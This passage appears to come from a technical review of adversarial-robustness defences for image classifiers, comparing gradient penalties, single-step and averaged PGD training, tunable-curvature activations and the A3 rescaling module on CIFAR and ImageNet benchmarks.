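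A gradient penalty can also be added to full PGD training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained their adversarially trained Swin-B for one more epoch with the penalty applied to attacked images. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 56.12% to 56.49%, and clean accuracy fell from 77.20% to 76.62%. The gain is small enough that it could just reflect a trade-off between the two accuracies, and they did not run a control with an extra epoch of PGD-3 alone.

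### Single-step methods against averaged PGD training

On CIFAR-10, several single-step methods are nearly as accurate under AutoAttack as averaged PGD training, so the table compares them on all three datasets. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under AutoAttack. LIET removes label information during training to prevent collapse, and GAT uses a regularisation term to guide the attack and smooth the loss.

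| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training with averaging | 82.36% / 50.49% | 57.62% / 26.90% | 48.07% / 19.77% |
| LIET | 80.68% / 49.99% | 50.47% / 26.64% | 44.80% / 19.88% |
| FGSM-PGI | 79.72% / 49.89% | 56.61% / 26.29% | 47.89% / 19.55% |
| NuAT | 80.98% / 50.10% | 52.63% / 14.41% | 26.63% / 10.20% |
| GAT | 85.10% / 49.15% | 65.52% / 22.06% | 57.33% / 11.33% |

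LIET comes within half a point of averaged PGD training in robust accuracy on every dataset, and takes 33 to 40% of the time. On Tiny-ImageNet it is 0.11 points ahead, about the size of the variation between runs. Pan and Yao emphasise robustness and time in this comparison, but LIET's clean accuracy is lower by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10, 3.3 on Tiny-ImageNet and 7.2 on CIFAR-100, where it loses an eighth of the clean accuracy in exchange for cutting training time by two thirds.

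FGSM-PGI is the better substitute on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. On both, its clean accuracy is within about one point of averaged PGD training's, and its robust accuracy is within 0.6 points. But it needs much more memory than PGD on Tiny-ImageNet.

On CIFAR-10, GAT is nearly five points more robust than PGD training without averaging, at almost the same clean accuracy, but GAT probably used averaging, which may explain much of that lead. Compared with averaged PGD training, GAT is 1.3 points less robust and has 2.7 points higher clean accuracy. On the harder datasets it loses much more robustness (8.4 points on Tiny-ImageNet) and gains about nine points of clean accuracy. The table includes each method at only one strength, so it can't show whether PGD training at a smaller ε would match GAT's clean accuracy and be more robust.

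### Activation functions with adjustable curvature

Smooth activations made the gradient penalty workable but barely affected adversarial training. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, argue that adversarial training does benefit from a smooth activation, provided that it bends sharply enough. They measure the bend by the largest second derivative, or how fast the slope changes at its fastest. One of their three adjustable functions is

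x / (1 + e^(−αx))

With α = 1, this is the ordinary SiLU, and its largest second derivative is 0.5. In general the value is α/2, so a larger α makes the bend sharper and the function more like ReLU. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with DAJAT, a form of adversarial training with extra augmentation, and tested it with AutoAttack at 8/255:

| Activation | Largest second derivative | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
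|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | infinite | 85.23% | 51.37% |
| GeLU | 0.80 | 84.88% | 51.69% |
| SiLU | 0.50 | 82.53% | 48.08% |
| ELU | 1.00 | 78.39% | 43.11% |
| SiLU with α = 14 | 7.00 | 87.24% | 54.79% |

The adjusted SiLU beats ReLU on both robust accuracy, by 3.4 points, and clean accuracy, by 2.0 points. Yu and colleagues report that the best values lie between 4 and 10 for two networks, two datasets and three kinds of adversarial training.

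The tuning was unequal, because Yu and colleagues tried α from 1 to 50 for each of three functions, while each competing defence appears in one standard form. They also trained each network only once. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of 50 equally good settings would score about 1.1 points above average by luck. That can't explain a gain of over three points, especially as all three functions score between 54.49% and 54.79% at the same curvature.

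Curvature is a poor predictor of robustness outside the study's own family of activation functions. ELU has higher curvature than GeLU but is 8.6 points less robust. The ranking of standard activations also changes between studies. SiLU is 3.3 points worse than ReLU in this study, but it was 1.8 points better in the ResNet-50s that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues adversarially trained. Anyone comparing two defences therefore can't assume that one activation is best for adversarial training in general.

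There is also a simpler explanation for part of the gain. The adjusted function equals SiLU(αx)/α. A ResNet can multiply the inputs to its activations by α in the batch normalisation layers and undo the scaling in its last layer, so networks with α = 1 and α = 14 can in principle compute the same functions. The 6.7-point difference must then come from training, for instance from the starting weights, learning rate or weight decay. Retuning these for the ordinary SiLU might recover some of the difference. Yu and colleagues attribute the gain to a flatter loss with respect to the network's weights, but they measured this flatness on networks trained without adversarial examples.

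All of these robustness results use adversarial training. It is an open question whether a sharper bend in the activation function would help a gradient penalty. It might well hurt, since the penalty fails with ReLU, which has the sharpest bend.

### Modules that rescale activations

Some architectural defences add a small module to an existing network and train the whole network adversarially. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, propose one called A3. It selects some of the channels in a late layer with a learned mask and shrinks every channel by a factor that depends on the mask. If s_1 is the total size of all the activations and s_2 is the part in the selected channels, the module computes

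f = ln(1 + s_2) / ln(1 + s_1)

It multiplies the selected channels by 1 − f and the others by f. If the total is 1,000 and the selected channels contribute 300, f is 0.83, so the selected channels shrink to 17% of their size and the others to 83%. During training, the network also runs in an opposite mode that enlarges the channels, and an additional ranking loss penalises the network whenever the shrinking mode has a higher loss than the enlarging one.

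These results are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD training. The results in the margin-loss column were computed with 30 steps of PGD. CAS is an older module that suppresses channels.

| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD-100, cross-entropy | PGD, margin loss | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No module | 85.04% | 47.51% | 48.19% | 44.28% |
| CAS | 82.45% | 48.93% | 50.20% | 43.40% |
| A3 | 84.37% | 57.01% | 52.33% | 47.28% |
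| A3, module switched off for the test | 85.11% | 48.87% | 51.62% | 46.72% |

A3 appears to add 9.5 points of robustness under 100-step PGD, but it adds only 3.0 under AutoAttack. The CAS module raises accuracy under PGD and lowers it under AutoAttack.

The last row separates the module's effect at test time from the effect of training with it. Gonçalves and colleagues trained the network with A3, then removed the module for the test. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell by only 0.6 points, so 2.4 of the 3.0 points gained came from training with the module and its extra losses. Accuracy under PGD-100 fell by 8.1 points, so the module's main effect at test time is to make PGD on the cross-entropy loss less effective. Accuracy under PGD on the margin loss, which passes through the same mask, changed by only 0.7 points. This suggests that the problem lies with the cross-entropy loss and not with the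 mask.

Someone who designed such a module using PGD alone would overestimate the benefit of the logarithms in the formula. Replacing them with the plain ratio s_2/s_1 lowers accuracy by about 7.5 points under PGD-100 (from 57.01% to 49.56%), but by only about 0.4 points under AutoAttack (from 47.28% to 46.85%).

A natural adaptive attack would search for adversarial examples with the module off, then continue the search with it on. Many of the examples should transfer, because the two versions share all their other weights. This attack would test the 0.6 points that come from the module itself, but not the larger part of the gain, which comes from training.

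The gain from training with A3 depends on the baseline. Gonçalves and colleagues report 44.28% for PGD training on ResNet-18, below A3's 47.28%, but Pang and colleagues got 48.5% without any module, and Pan and Yao got 50.49% with weight averaging. On WideResNet-34-10, the best A3 result on CIFAR-10 is 51.62%, compared with 52.2% for Pang and colleagues' PGD training and 53.8% for their TRADES. A3 improved on the baseline in every combination of network, dataset and training method that Gonçalves and colleagues tried, so the effect is probably real under their settings. It could still vanish with a better baseline, for instance if the extra losses mainly make up for the lack of weight averaging or early stopping.

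The added computation is too small to be a problem here. The module adds 2.4% to the number of weights in ResNet-18 and 0.4% to the FLOPs of a forward pass. The extra losses require a few more computations in training, but these are minor compared with ten steps of PGD.

### The RobustBench leaderboard

The best network on the undated RobustBench project page has 73.71% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, 23 points more than averaged PGD training in the FastAT Benchmark. None of the changes above produces a gain close to that size. Pan and Yao note that leaderboard entries differ in network, training schedule and use of generated images. They cite Bartoldson and colleagues as one example of heavy reliance on generated images, but that defence was still a form of adversarial training, ten-step TRADES.

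On ImageNet, network size alone can change robust accuracy by a few points. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues describe the adversarially trained Swin Transformers as the state of the art in 2024. The public base-size network has 56.16% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the larger Swin-L has 59.56%. This 3.4-point difference is not much smaller than the 4.5-point difference between PGD-3 and the gradient penalty when both are used on the same network. A large network trained with the penalty could therefore rank close to a smaller one trained with PGD, even if PGD training were better at either size.
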